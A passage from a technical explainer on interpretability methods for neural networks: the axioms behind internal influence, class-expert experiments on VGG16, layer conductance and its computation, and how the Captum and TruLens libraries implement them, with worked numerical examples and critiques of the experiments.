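$$P\left(\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_i}=\frac{\partial f_2}{\partial x_i}\right)=1 \;\Rightarrow\; \chi_i(f_1,P)=\chi_i(f_2,P)$$

Distribution linearity requires that if P is a mixture of other distributions, the influence over P is the same mixture of their influences:

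$$P=\int w(a)\,P_a\,da \;\Rightarrow\; \chi_i(f,P)=\int w(a)\,\chi_i(f,P_a)\,da$$

A small example shows why the average gradient is the only measure that satisfies these axioms. Let f(x) = x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>, and suppose P puts all its weight on the point (2, 5), where the partial derivative with respect to x<sub>1</sub> is 5. The linear function 5x<sub>1</sub> has the same derivative, and linear agreement gives x<sub>1</sub> an influence of 5 on it. Distributional marginality then requires x<sub>1</sub> to have the same influence on f. At (2, 1), the same argument gives an influence of 1. If P is an even mixture of the two points, distribution linearity makes the influence 3. Every distribution is a mixture of single points, so the argument covers every case.

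Each axiom also has a drawback. Linear agreement makes influence a rate of change, so the size of a unit's activation does not affect its score. For the earlier function 3z<sub>1</sub> − 2z<sub>2</sub>, the influences are 3 and −2 however large the activations are. Dhamdhere and colleagues soon objected that such scores can have misleading signs, and Leino's team replied that influence need not add up to the change in the output.

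Distribution linearity allows opposite effects to cancel. If a unit has a gradient of 2 on half of a class's photographs and −2 on the other half, its influence over the class is zero, the same as that of a unit with no effect.

Distributional marginality means that only gradients at inputs in P count. Leino's team chose this axiom because a network's behaviour far from its data is unpredictable. But it also means that a saturated unit can score zero, as y does at x = 1, even though the output depends on it. Leino's team note that a user who wants to rule this out must build a baseline into P. If the baseline is a black picture, the points between it and a photograph are darkened photographs, which may be unlike anything in the data. Fixing the zero score this way can therefore mean relying on the network's behaviour far from its data, which the axiom was meant to prevent. The team criticise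 Integrated Gradients for the same weakness.

### From inputs to hidden units

Two further axioms extend the measure to hidden units. Slice invariance requires a unit's influence to stay the same however the user cuts the rest of the network, as long as the unit computes the same thing and affects the output in the same way. In symbols, for two slices (g<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>1</sub>) and (g<sub>2</sub>, h<sub>2</sub>), the unit's influence must be equal if, for all inputs x and all values z<sub>j</sub>,

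$$h_1(x)_j=h_2(x)_j \quad\text{and}\quad g_1\big(h_1(x)_{-j},z_j\big)=g_2\big(h_2(x)_{-j},z_j\big)$$

where the subscript −j means every unit in the layer except j.

Preprocessing links hidden units to inputs. Imagine a network that takes a rectangle's width, height and area as inputs, and another that takes only the width and height, computes the area in a hidden unit, and then does the same as the first. The axiom requires the hidden unit to have the same influence as the input it replaces:

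$$P\big(X_i=h_i(X_{-i})\big)=1,\;\; f_2(x_{-i})=f_1\big(x_{-i},h_i(x_{-i})\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \chi_i(f_1,P)=\chi_i^{s}(f_2,P)$$

The left-hand influence is the input's, and the right-hand influence is that of the hidden unit at the slice s that exposes it.

To prove this, Leino and colleagues take any hidden unit and cut the network again, so that the new slice contains all the original inputs plus that unit. By slice invariance, the unit's influence does not change. The unit is now an extra input whose value is fully determined by the original inputs, so the preprocessing axiom gives it the influence of an input. The earlier theorem shows that this influence is the average partial derivative.

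Uniqueness requires all five axioms, because the proof relies on the earlier theorem. The paper states that slice invariance and preprocessing are enough to single out the measure, but a measure that scores every input and every unit zero also satisfies both.

Expressing a unit's influence as a percentage of its layer's total would violate the slice invariance axiom. Slicing the network differently can group the same unit with different units, which can change the total and therefore the percentage.

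Preprocessing treats a hidden unit as though it could change independently of the inputs that determine it. The score for the area unit describes what would happen if the area grew while the width and height stayed the same, which is impossible for a rectangle. This also weakens the case for distributional marginality. One network might output the area it receives, while another ignores the area and multiplies the width by the height. The two networks agree on every rectangle, yet the influence of the area is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Using only real rectangles does not remove the difference, because a gradient also depends on the outputs for slightly altered inputs that no longer describe rectangles.

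The difference is informative for someone studying how a network works, because the two networks compute the answer differently, but it is a problem for anyone who treats an explanation as proof that a classifier is fair. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proves that for any classifier one can construct another with the same training, validation and test error but arbitrarily manipulated explanation maps. It also demonstrates this for several explanation methods, architectures and datasets.

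### Class experts in VGG16

In the removal test described earlier, the output dropped steeply as Leino and colleagues switched off the most influential of the 4,096 units in VGG16's first fully connected layer, even with the class-wide ranking. They therefore suspected that a small, consistent set of units was enough to recognise each class.

To test this, they instead kept only the most influential units. For each class, they computed every unit's influence on the class's output, averaged over photographs of that class. They kept the α units with the largest positive influence and the β units with the most negative influence, set all the others to zero, and ran the remaining layers unchanged. They then recorded only whether the network answered with that class or any other.

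They called such a reduced network an expert if it had better recall than the original network, with comparable or better precision. Recall is the share of the class's photographs that the network recognises, and precision is the share of its answers for that class that are correct. For comparison, they built experts from the units with the highest average activation.

| Class | Recall of the original network | Recall of the expert chosen by influence | Recall of the expert chosen by activation |
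|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Precision was 1.0 in every case. Ranking by influence worked better than ranking by activation for all five classes, and the difference was larger for small experts. Influence-based experts could match the original network with as little as 1 per cent of the layer, whereas activation-based experts needed at least half of it and had zero recall at about 1 per cent. The experiment compared influence only with activation, so it does not show whether influence also does better than gradient times activation.

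A grid of results for one randomly selected class, which Leino and colleagues scored by F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, gives more detail:

| Positive units kept (α) | Negative units kept (β) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 32 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 256 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 512 | 0.94 |
| 2,048 | 2,048 (the whole layer) | 0.69 |

Sixteen units, or 0.4 per cent of the layer, were therefore enough to beat the full layer on this class. This shows that a few units in one late layer carry enough information to separate one class from the rest. It does not show that 1 per cent of the network can replace the whole, because the expert still uses all of VGG16's convolutional layers, which do most of the processing needed to recognise the picture.

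The recall figures are probably too high because of how Leino's team tuned the experts. They tried many values of α and β, with 156 combinations in the grid alone, and kept those with the best recall. They describe no held-out images, so the reported recall may come from the same images they used to choose the number of units. Tuning alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.14 to 0.71, but it could account for some of the smaller differences.

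The perfect precision is also weaker evidence than it appears. The F1 scores in the grid are consistent with a test set of 71 photographs of the class and about 77 others. A network that wrongly accepted 1 per cent of other pictures would often make no mistakes on 77 of them, but across ImageNet's 1,000 classes it would produce about ten false positives for every photograph of the class.

An expert can also gain recall simply by assigning more pictures to its class. When Leino and colleagues kept the 256 units with the most positive influence and none with negative influence, F1 was 0.648, exactly the score a network would get on a test set of that size by assigning every picture to the class. The units with negative influence evidently help the network reject other pictures, and the best expert in the grid kept equal numbers of positive and negative units.

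The original network's recall averaged only 0.46 over the five classes, although VGG16 classifies about 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, so there was unusual room for improvement. Lowering the original network's threshold for the class would also have raised its recall, but the experiment did not test this alternative. The results therefore support influence as a way to find units that matter for a class, but they do not establish that removing the other units makes the network better at recognising the class.

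### Why "sports car" rather than "convertible"

The expert experiment used the output for one class, but Leino and colleagues used a comparative quantity to study how VGG16 distinguishes two similar classes. They worked at conv4_1, a convolutional layer in the middle of the network with twice the resolution of the last convolutional layer in each direction.

"Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks" starts with a photograph of a sports car and finds the two units with the most influence on the network's output for "sports car". To show what each unit responds to, the paper computes the influence of every pixel on that unit and brightens or darkens the photograph accordingly. One unit responds to a wheel and the other to the side of the car.

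They then repeated the procedure with the output for "sports car" minus the output for "convertible" as the quantity of interest. The most influential unit now responded to the region containing the hard top, which a convertible lacks. For most cars in a larger set that the network had labelled "sports car", the most influential feature map for this comparison also highlighted the top of the car.

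Subtraction explains why the wheels dropped out. Because the derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives, a unit's influence on the comparison equals its influence on "sports car" minus its influence on "convertible". Suppose that w is the activation of a wheel detector, r is the activation of a roof detector, and the two outputs are

$$f_{\text{sports}}=4w+2r,\qquad f_{\text{conv}}=4w-r,\qquad f_{\text{sports}}-f_{\text{conv}}=3r$$

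The wheel detector has the most influence on "sports car", scoring 4 to the roof detector's 2. When "sports car" is compared with "convertible", the wheel detector's influence is 0 and the roof detector's is 3. The score of 3 alone does not show whether the roof counts for "sports car", against "convertible" or, as in this example, both. Finding out requires looking at the roof detector's influence on each class separately.

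Leino's team subtracted softmax probabilities instead of raw class scores, so a unit that affected only the score for "pickup truck" could also have some influence on the difference.

In this example, the wheel, the side and the roof each have their own unit, a separation that Grad-CAM loses by adding its feature maps together. But the evidence is a few pictures that people interpreted by eye, and the roof unit could be responding to the roofline, the windows or a reflection. Leino's team did not edit the roofs in the photographs or switch off the roof unit to see whether the network would then answer "convertible".

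### The version in common software

Many users know internal influence only as one special case. Captum's *Layer Attribution*, part of the library's documentation, defines it as the integral of a layer's gradients along the path from a baseline x′ to the input x:

$$\chi_j=\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\right|_{z=h(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}d\alpha$$

This is the general formula with P spread evenly along the path. By default, the baseline is zero and the software uses 50 points. A user who wants the influence over a whole class, as in the expert experiment, has to compute and average the gradients separately.

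TruLens' *Attribution Methods* describes another implementation, in which the user can choose the slice, quantity and distribution, and compare two classes. For hidden layers, TruLens' *Attribution Parameterization* recommends moving the slice but leaving the distribution at the input. The path is then straight at the input, while the hidden activations follow whatever curve the earlier layers produce.

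The two libraries use the name InternalInfluence for different calculations. Captum returns the average gradient along the path, while TruLens by default multiplies it by the unit's activation, which turns an influence into an attribution. In the saturated example, the average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the activation of 2 gives 1, the whole output.

Researchers have since applied the path version to language models. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) used it to study why BERT, a model that fills in missing words, chooses "is" instead of "are" in a sentence. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes IG-inputs, a method that averages a unit's gradient along the same kind of path and multiplies it by the total change in the unit's activation. This approximates conductance well if the activation changes at a roughly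 constant rate along the path.

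## Layer conductance, 2018, and how it is computed

Internal influence measures how sensitive the output is to a unit, but not how much the unit's activation changes between the baseline and the input. In May 2018, three months after internal influence appeared, Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed conductance, which includes both. They defined a unit's conductance as the amount of Integrated Gradients attribution that flows through it.

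### Splitting Integrated Gradients with the chain rule

If every route from input to output passes through the layer z = h(x), the chain rule splits the gradient that Integrated Gradients averages into one term per unit:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}=\sum_j \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Each term multiplies the effect of feature i on unit j by the effect of unit j on the output. Keeping only unit j's term in the Integrated Gradients formula gives the conductance of unit j for feature i:

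$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Both derivatives refer to the point x′ + α(x − x′) on the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The unit's total conductance is the sum over all input features:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x)=\sum_i \mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}_i(x)$$

Dhamdhere and colleagues use total conductance to compare units, and the per-input form to find which parts of the input a unit responds to. For example, to illustrate the filter that responds to glare, they scale each pixel of the photograph by its per-input conductance. They score a whole filter by adding the conductances of its units.

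A layer with two inputs and two units shows how the two forms are related. Let z<sub>1</sub> = x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> = x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>, and let the output be z<sub>1</sub>z<sub>2</sub>. At a fraction α of the way along the line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (3, 1), z<sub>1</sub> is 4α and z<sub>2</sub> is 2α. The gradient of the output with respect to z<sub>1</sub> is z<sub>2</sub>, which averages 1 over the line, and the gradient with respect to z<sub>2</sub> is z<sub>1</sub>, which averages 2. The input x<sub>1</sub> changes by 3 and raises both units equally, so it contributes 3 through z<sub>1</sub> and 6 through z<sub>2</sub>. The input x<sub>2</sub> changes by 1 and raises z<sub>1</sub> but lowers z<sub>2</sub>.

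| | Through z<sub>1</sub> | Through z<sub>2</sub> | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| x<sub>1</sub> | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| x<sub>2</sub> | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Total conductance | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Each row sums to a feature's Integrated Gradients attribution, and each column sums to a unit's total conductance. The two units have the same total, but the total for z<sub>2</sub> combines a large positive contribution from one feature with a negative contribution from the other.

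### Why the conductances add up

The bottom right-hand entry of the table is the change in the output, 8 − 0. Conductance satisfies completeness because adding up all the entries gives the same number by rows as by columns:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x)=\sum_i\sum_j \mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}_i(x)=\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)=F(x)-F(x')$$

The middle step uses the chain rule, and the last uses the completeness of Integrated Gradients.

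The proof fails if some information bypasses the layer, because the chain rule then has an extra term that belongs to no unit in the layer. For example, if z = 2x and the output is z + x, the output rises by 3 as x goes from 0 to 1, but the conductance of z is only 2. The other 1 comes from the connection that skips the layer. ResNets have many such connections, since each block adds its own input to the output of its convolutions. The block's output after the addition is therefore a full cut through the network, but a convolution inside the block is not.

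The proof also requires the gradient to exist almost everywhere on the line. A ReLU has no gradient at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. However, the line normally crosses such points one at a time, and single points do not affect the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues state that networks made of ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling layers meet their version of this condition.

### Linearity and insensitivity

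If everything after the layer is linear, so that the output is az<sub>1</sub> + bz<sub>2</sub>, the gradient with respect to z<sub>1</sub> is a at every point on the line. The conductance of z<sub>1</sub> is then a times the total change in its activation, a(z<sub>1</sub>(x) − z<sub>1</sub>(x′)). Dhamdhere and colleagues call this property linearity and treat it as a sanity check. In the linear case, resetting a unit to its baseline activation would also lower the output by exactly the unit's conductance.

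In a class activation mapping (CAM) network, the class score is a linear function of the activations in the last convolutional layer. Each unit has a fixed weight of w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>/Z, so its conductance is that weight times the change in its activation from the baseline image to the input. The conductances at one position add up to 1/Z times the input's CAM value there minus the baseline's.

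In *Captum*, the paper that introduced the software library of that name, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) computed conductance for ten units in the last linear layer of a network that predicts house prices. The scores agreed with the layer's learned weights. Much of this agreement follows automatically from linearity, so the result is a better check on the software than on the network.

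Conductance also gives a score of zero to two kinds of units that should score zero. If changing a unit does not change the output, ∂g/∂z<sub>j</sub> is zero, and if changing the inputs does not change the unit, every ∂z<sub>j</sub>/∂x<sub>i</sub> is zero. Raw activation can give a nonzero score to a unit that does not affect the output, since a unit with an activation of 5 scores 5 whether or not it is used. Gradient times activation and internal influence can give nonzero scores to units that stay constant when the inputs change, such as the earlier one with an influence of 3.

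A conductance of zero for a constant unit means that the unit accounts for none of the difference between the output for this input and the output for the baseline, although the network may still depend on the unit.

Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that splitting Integrated Gradients by the chain rule is mathematically natural, but they do not prove that conductance is the only measure with these properties. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that one of the 2017 paper's uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients itself was false as stated. The claim relied on a cost-sharing theorem for functions that never decrease, whereas a network's output can fall as an input rises. They recovered a version of the claim by adding another axiom.

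### Conductance as a path through the hidden layer

The original formula pairs every unit with every input feature, which is more detail than the total requires. In July 2018, Shrikumar and colleagues showed that the derivatives with respect to the input can drop out. On the straight line, feature i has the value x′<sub>i</sub> + α(x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>), so the factor x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub> is the rate at which the feature changes with α. Substituting this rate and moving the sum over features inside the integral gives

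$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x)=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\left(\sum_i \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\right)d\alpha$$

By the chain rule, the sum in brackets is the rate at which the unit's own activation changes with α:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x)=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{dz_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Conductance multiplies the output's sensitivity to the unit by the change in the unit's activation at each point along the path, then sums the products. Internal influence over the same path omits the change in activation.

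Sundararajan and colleagues had already defined path Integrated Gradients, a general version of their method that can follow a curve instead of a straight line. The last formula is path Integrated Gradients with the hidden layer as the input. It follows the curve that the layer's activations trace as the network's input moves in a straight line from the baseline to x.

The shape of this curve affects the scores. Suppose that z<sub>1</sub> = x, z<sub>2</sub> = x<sup>2</sup>, and the output is z<sub>1</sub>z<sub>2</sub>, with x going from 0 to 1. Both units start at 0 and end at 1, and they play the same role in the product. A straight line between the two states of the layer gives each unit one half, as in the earlier table of products and capped sums. Along the actual curve, the conductances are

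$$\mathrm{Cond}^{1}=\int_0^1 \alpha^2\cdot 1\,d\alpha=\tfrac13,\qquad \mathrm{Cond}^{2}=\int_0^1 \alpha\cdot 2\alpha\,d\alpha=\tfrac23$$

The second unit receives more credit because it rises mostly after z<sub>1</sub> is already large, when the output responds more strongly to z<sub>2</sub>. The two units are interchangeable at the input itself, so the difference in credit comes from how they respond to partly darkened versions of it.

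A unit can have a nonzero conductance even if its activation is the same at the baseline and the input. Integrated Gradients gives an input feature zero attribution in that case. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this guarantee need not hold on paths where a feature rises and then falls, and hidden activations often do this. For example, let x go from 0 to 2, let z<sub>1</sub> = min(x, 1), and let z<sub>2</sub> equal x until x = 1 and then fall back to 0. If the output is z<sub>1</sub>z<sub>2</sub>, each unit gains a conductance of ½ while both rise. The conductance of z<sub>2</sub> then decreases by 1 as z<sub>2</sub> falls, because z<sub>1</sub> stays at 1. The final conductances are ½ and −½, although z<sub>2</sub> and the output are both zero at the baseline and the input.

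### The sum and what it saves

To compute conductance, a program replaces the integral with a sum over n steps. Write x<sup>(k)</sup> for the input after k steps, so that x<sup>(0)</sup> is the baseline and x<sup>(n)</sup> is x. Shrikumar and colleagues use

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,j}(x)\approx\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left.\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\right|_{x^{(k)}}\Big(z_j\big(x^{(k)}\big)-z_j\big(x^{(k-1)}\big)\Big)$$

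The program runs each of these inputs through the network, records the layer's activations, and propagates the gradient of the output back to the layer. For each unit, it then multiplies the gradient by the change in activation since the previous step and adds up these products over all the steps.

The new formula is faster because it never differentiates the hidden units with respect to the input. An ordinary backward pass computes the derivatives of only one number, so applying the original formula literally to the roughly 100,000 units in VGG16's last convolutional layer would take about 100,000 extra backward passes at every point on the line. The new formula takes one backward pass per point, however many units the layer has. Dhamdhere and colleagues had written that their TensorFlow implementation "didn't scale very well", and had limited one experiment to 100 images for that reason.

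Shrikumar and colleagues did not time the original implementation, so they give no measured speed-up. They did compare their version with DeepLIFT, an older method that uses only the activations at the baseline and the input. On a small network that recognises handwritten digits, conductance took 564 seconds with 10 steps and 1,083 seconds with 100, against about 15 seconds for DeepLIFT. They note that processing several images at once would have narrowed the gap. DeepLIFT's drawback is that its scores can depend on how the later layers are implemented, whereas conductance depends only on the activations along the path and the function from those activations to the output.

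### Three units worked in full

A network with one input and three hidden units shows how conductance differs from the other measures. The baseline is 0, the input is 2, and the units and output are

$$h_1=x,\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1),\qquad h_3=-x$$

$$F=\min(h_1,1)+3h_2+0.5h_3$$

The output is 0 at the baseline and 1 + 3 − 1 = 3 at the input.

| Measure | h<sub>1</sub> | h<sub>2</sub> | h<sub>3</sub> | Sum |
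|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Internal influence over the path | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Conductance | 1 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| Drop in output when the unit is set to 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 3 |

The first unit contributes through min(h<sub>1</sub>, 1), which stops rising when x reaches 1. Its gradient at the input is therefore zero, and so is its gradient times activation. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the internal influence is 0.5. Conductance adds up the gradient over the unit's increase from 0 to 2. Only the increase from 0 to 1 counts, so the conductance is 1, the amount this unit adds to the output.

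The second unit has the smallest activation in absolute terms but contributes the most, because its weight is 3. All the other measures give it a score of 3. Internal influence is 3 because the gradient with respect to the unit is 3 along the whole path, even while the unit is inactive. It matches the other scores only because the unit's activation changes by exactly 1. Doubling the unit's activation and halving its weight would halve its internal influence but leave its conductance at 3.

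The third unit lowers the output by 1, yet its internal influence is positive. This sign is correct for a sensitivity, since raising h<sub>3</sub> would raise the output, but wrong for a contribution. Dhamdhere and colleagues objected to signs of this kind. The unit's activation fell from 0 to −2 along the path, and conductance multiplies the positive gradient by this negative change, which gives a negative value.

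IG-inputs, the approximation to conductance used on language models, is exact in this network, where it gives 0.5 × 2, 3 × 1 and 0.5 × (−2). For the product of x and x<sup>2</sup> above, it gives 1/3 and 1/2, which add up to 5/6 instead of 1, because z<sub>2</sub> changes fastest where the output's gradient with respect to z<sub>2</sub> is highest.

Ablation agrees with conductance here because the output is a sum of separate terms, one per unit, and all three units are zero at the baseline. Neither condition holds in general. Only conductance is guaranteed to sum to F(2) − F(0) = 3.

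Gradient times activation can also be too large, though not in this network. Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate the problem with a unit y = x and the output max(y − 1, 0). They place the input just below 1, but the gradient there is zero, so the example works only just above 1. At x = 1.1, the output and the conductance are both 0.1, while gradient times activation is 1.1. Gradient times activation is too large because it applies the slope at x = 1.1 to the whole distance from zero, although the output is flat up to x = 1.

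### Steps and accuracy in Captum

Captum's LayerConductance class computes total conductance with the formula of Shrikumar and colleagues, except that it takes the gradient at the start of each step instead of the end.

The difference disappears as the number of steps grows, but it is visible with five equal steps in the three-unit network. The inputs are 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and h<sub>1</sub> rises by 0.4 at each step. Two steps end below x = 1, where the gradient is 1, so Shrikumar and colleagues' version gives h<sub>1</sub> a conductance of 0.8. Three steps start below x = 1, so Captum's version gives 1.2. The error comes entirely from the step that contains the bend at x = 1. With 50 equal steps, the error is at most 0.04.

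By default, though, Captum spaces the points unevenly, using the positions from Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a numerical integration method that places more points near the ends of the interval. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, a guide to the input version, recommends this method as the fastest to converge. Gauss–Legendre quadrature is accurate because it combines these positions with a particular set of weights, but LayerConductance uses only the positions. It doesn't need the weights because the change in activation already serves as the size of each step, but without them it loses the method's usual advantage.

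The points also lie strictly inside the interval, so the sum starts slightly after the baseline and stops slightly before the input. With the default of 50 steps, it misses only about 0.05 per cent of the path at each end. With five steps the loss is noticeable:

| | Exact conductance | Captum, 5 equal steps | Captum, 5 default steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| h<sub>1</sub> | 1 | 1.20 | 1.17 |
| h<sub>2</sub> | 3 | 3.00 | 2.80 |
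| h<sub>3</sub> | −1 | −1.00 | −0.93 |
| Sum | 3 | 3.20 | 3.04 |

Users can get equal steps that include both ends by setting the method to "riemann_trapezoid".

Captum can also return a convergence delta, the difference between the sum of the scores and the actual change in the output. In the table, the delta is 0.20 for equal steps and 0.04 for the default. All three of the default's scores are wrong, but their errors partly cancel, so the default looks more accurate by this test. A safer check is to double the number of steps and see whether the individual scores change. If the delta stays large no matter how many steps one adds, information is probably bypassing the chosen layer.

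More steps require more computation. According to Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*, conductance and internal influence pass each example through the network once per step, while Grad-CAM passes it through only once. At 50 steps, a thousand photographs therefore take about 50,000 forward and backward passes, compared with 1,000 for Grad-CAM.

By default, Captum processes all the steps at once, which can use up the computer's memory. Captum's *FAQ* suggests either using fewer steps, which loses some accuracy, or setting internal_batch_size, which divides the work into smaller batches but takes longer. For conductance, each batch must hold at least two points per example, because the calculation needs the change in activation between neighbouring points.

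### Choosing a layer's input or output

The library's three main layer methods score a module's output unless the user sets attribute_to_layer_input to True. In PyTorch, a convolution and the ReLU after it are often separate modules, so the convolution's output is the value before the ReLU.

This choice does not affect conductance. Write u for a unit's value before the ReLU and r for its value after. By the chain rule,

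$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial u}\,\frac{du}{d\alpha}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial r}\,\frac{dr}{du}\,\frac{du}{d\alpha}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial r}\,\frac{dr}{d\alpha}$$

so the two integrals are equal. Internal influence does change. In the three-unit network, h<sub>2</sub> has an internal influence of 3 after its ReLU but only 1.5 before it, because the ReLU blocks the gradient over the first half of the path. Grad-CAM heatmaps can change too. Before the ReLU, activations can be negative, and a negative activation in a map with a negative weight counts as evidence for the class.

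The input and output of a pooling or fully connected layer consist of different units, so even conductance gives a different list of scores for each. If a network uses the same module more than once, Captum generally scores only its last use. Someone whose network reuses a single ReLU module throughout may therefore get scores for only the last ReLU without realizing it.

### Default settings

| Setting | LayerConductance | InternalInfluence | LayerGradCam |
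|---|---|---|---|
| Result | One score per unit | One score per unit | One score per position |
| Number of steps | 50 | 50 | None, uses only the input |
| Placement of points | Gauss–Legendre | Gauss–Legendre | Not applicable |
| Baseline | Zero | Zero | None |
| Side of the layer | Output | Output | Output |
| Convergence delta | Available | Not available | Not available |
| ReLU on the scores | No | No | Only on request |

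The zero baseline sets the values that enter the network to zero, after any preprocessing. Many ImageNet networks take images with the average colour subtracted. For them, an input of zeros is a plain image in that average colour, and a user who wants a black baseline has to supply one. Captum computes attributions for whatever number the network returns. If the network ends in a softmax, that number is a probability, so computing attributions for the class score requires a version of the network without the softmax.

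Unlike the original Grad-CAM, LayerGradCam leaves out the final ReLU unless the user sets relu_attributions to True, although the overview of algorithms on Captum's website includes it. In the earlier example with two feature maps, the default result therefore keeps the −1 in the upper right-hand corner, and rescaling that result to the range 0 to 1 for display causes the distortion described there. LayerGradCam returns the small grid, and a separate function stretches it over the photograph. Setting attr_dim_summation to False keeps the weighted feature maps separate, which shows how much each filter contributed at each position.

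LayerIntegratedGradients is one of two other Captum methods whose names are easily confused with conductance. Like conductance, it scores every unit in a layer, and the scores satisfy completeness. But Captum's code for it moves the layer's activations in a straight line from their baseline values to their final values, instead of along the curve they actually take. For the product of x and x<sup>2</sup>, it returns ½ and ½, where conductance gives 1/3 and 2/3. The straight line treats interchangeable units equally, but it can pass through combinations of activations that no input on the path produces.

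Shrikumar and colleagues called their version of total conductance Neuron Integrated Gradients. In Captum's *Neuron Attribution*, NeuronIntegratedGradients is a different method that explains one hidden unit's activation in terms of the input and does not involve the network's output. The NeuronConductance class computes per-input conductance for one unit at a time. Its scores should add up to that unit's total from LayerConductance, but the two classes place their integration points differently by default, so small discrepancies are normal.

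## Conductance and internal influence compared

The 2018 paper that introduced conductance tested it against internal influence, activation and gradient times activation. Removing the filters with the highest conductance changed an image classifier's predictions far more often than removing those with the highest internal influence. But gradient times activation, which takes much less computation, predicted the effect of removing a single filter better than conductance did. Leino and colleagues, who had proposed internal influence, replied that their measure serves a different purpose.

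In all these tests, internal influence means the version that averages gradients along the path from the baseline to the input.

### Removing filters from an image classifier

Dhamdhere and colleagues examined 5,484 filters in nine layers of GoogLeNet. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance for the top class's score. They switched these filters off one at a time and recorded how far the score fell. To switch a filter off, they set its bias to minus infinity, so that its ReLU always returned zero. They then repeated the procedure with the other three measures, and later ran a similar test on a text classifier.

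| Measure | Correlation with the drop, image classifier | Correlation with the drop, text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues discount the result for gradient times activation as an artefact of the test. Gradient times activation estimates how far the output would fall if one filter's activation went to zero while the rest of the layer stayed the same, and removing filters one at a time measures that same drop. Both methods also fail in the same way when units are redundant. In the earlier capped sum, both give each unit a score of zero. Conductance gives each unit one half, which would be an error by this test.

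The objection is reasonable, but it also weakens the evidence for conductance, because a correlation of 0.79 means less if the test is a poor standard. Gradient times activation is the better choice for someone who only wants to know what removing one filter would do, because it needs one backward pass instead of about 50.

Internal influence was at a disadvantage because it does not account for the size of the activation. Suppose one filter has an activation of 0.1 and raises the output by 3 per unit of activation, while another has an activation of 2 and raises the output by 1 per unit. Internal influence ranks the first filter higher, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.3, compared with 2 for the second. Multiplying influence by activation would correct the ranking here, but the experiment did not include that version.

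Dhamdhere and colleagues also removed filters cumulatively, in order of conductance, until the network changed its prediction. This took 3.7 filters on average, and more than ten for only 3 of the 100 photographs. When they removed the ten filters with the highest influence instead, the prediction changed for only 5 photographs.

Part of this large difference may come from ranking filters from nine layers together. Influence, unlike conductance, has an arbitrary scale in each layer, so a combined ranking by influence can favour a layer simply because its activations are small. The experiment also did not compare conductance with gradient times activation or random removal.

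Lundstrom and colleagues later included random removal in a test on ResNet-152, another ImageNet classifier. They averaged each neuron's conductance over the training images and set neurons to zero in order of their scores. In an early convolutional layer, removing the highest-scoring neurons first quickly destroyed the network's accuracy, and removing the lowest-scoring ones first generally preserved it better than random removal. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference. Lundstrom and colleagues suggest that importance is spread evenly across that layer because the network has to distinguish 1,000 classes.

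### Choosing filters for a new classifier

The 2019 version of Dhamdhere and colleagues' conductance paper omits the removal experiments and uses feature selection instead. The idea is that if a filter matters for a class, a new classifier should be able to use it to recognise that class.

They chose four sets of five ImageNet classes: one of dog breeds, one of water vessels and two chosen at random. For each measure, they combined each filter's scores over about 30 photographs per class and kept the filters with the highest totals. They then trained a linear classifier on only those filters and tested it on about 20 other photographs per class. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

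| Measure | Accuracy with 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 68.85% | 81.58% | 85.99% | 87.79% |
| Gradient times activation | 56.94% | 76.01% | 79.74% | 84.39% |
| Internal influence | 48.50% | 62.23% | 71.37% | 72.50% |
| Activation | 46.52% | 48.51% | 55.81% | 60.45% |

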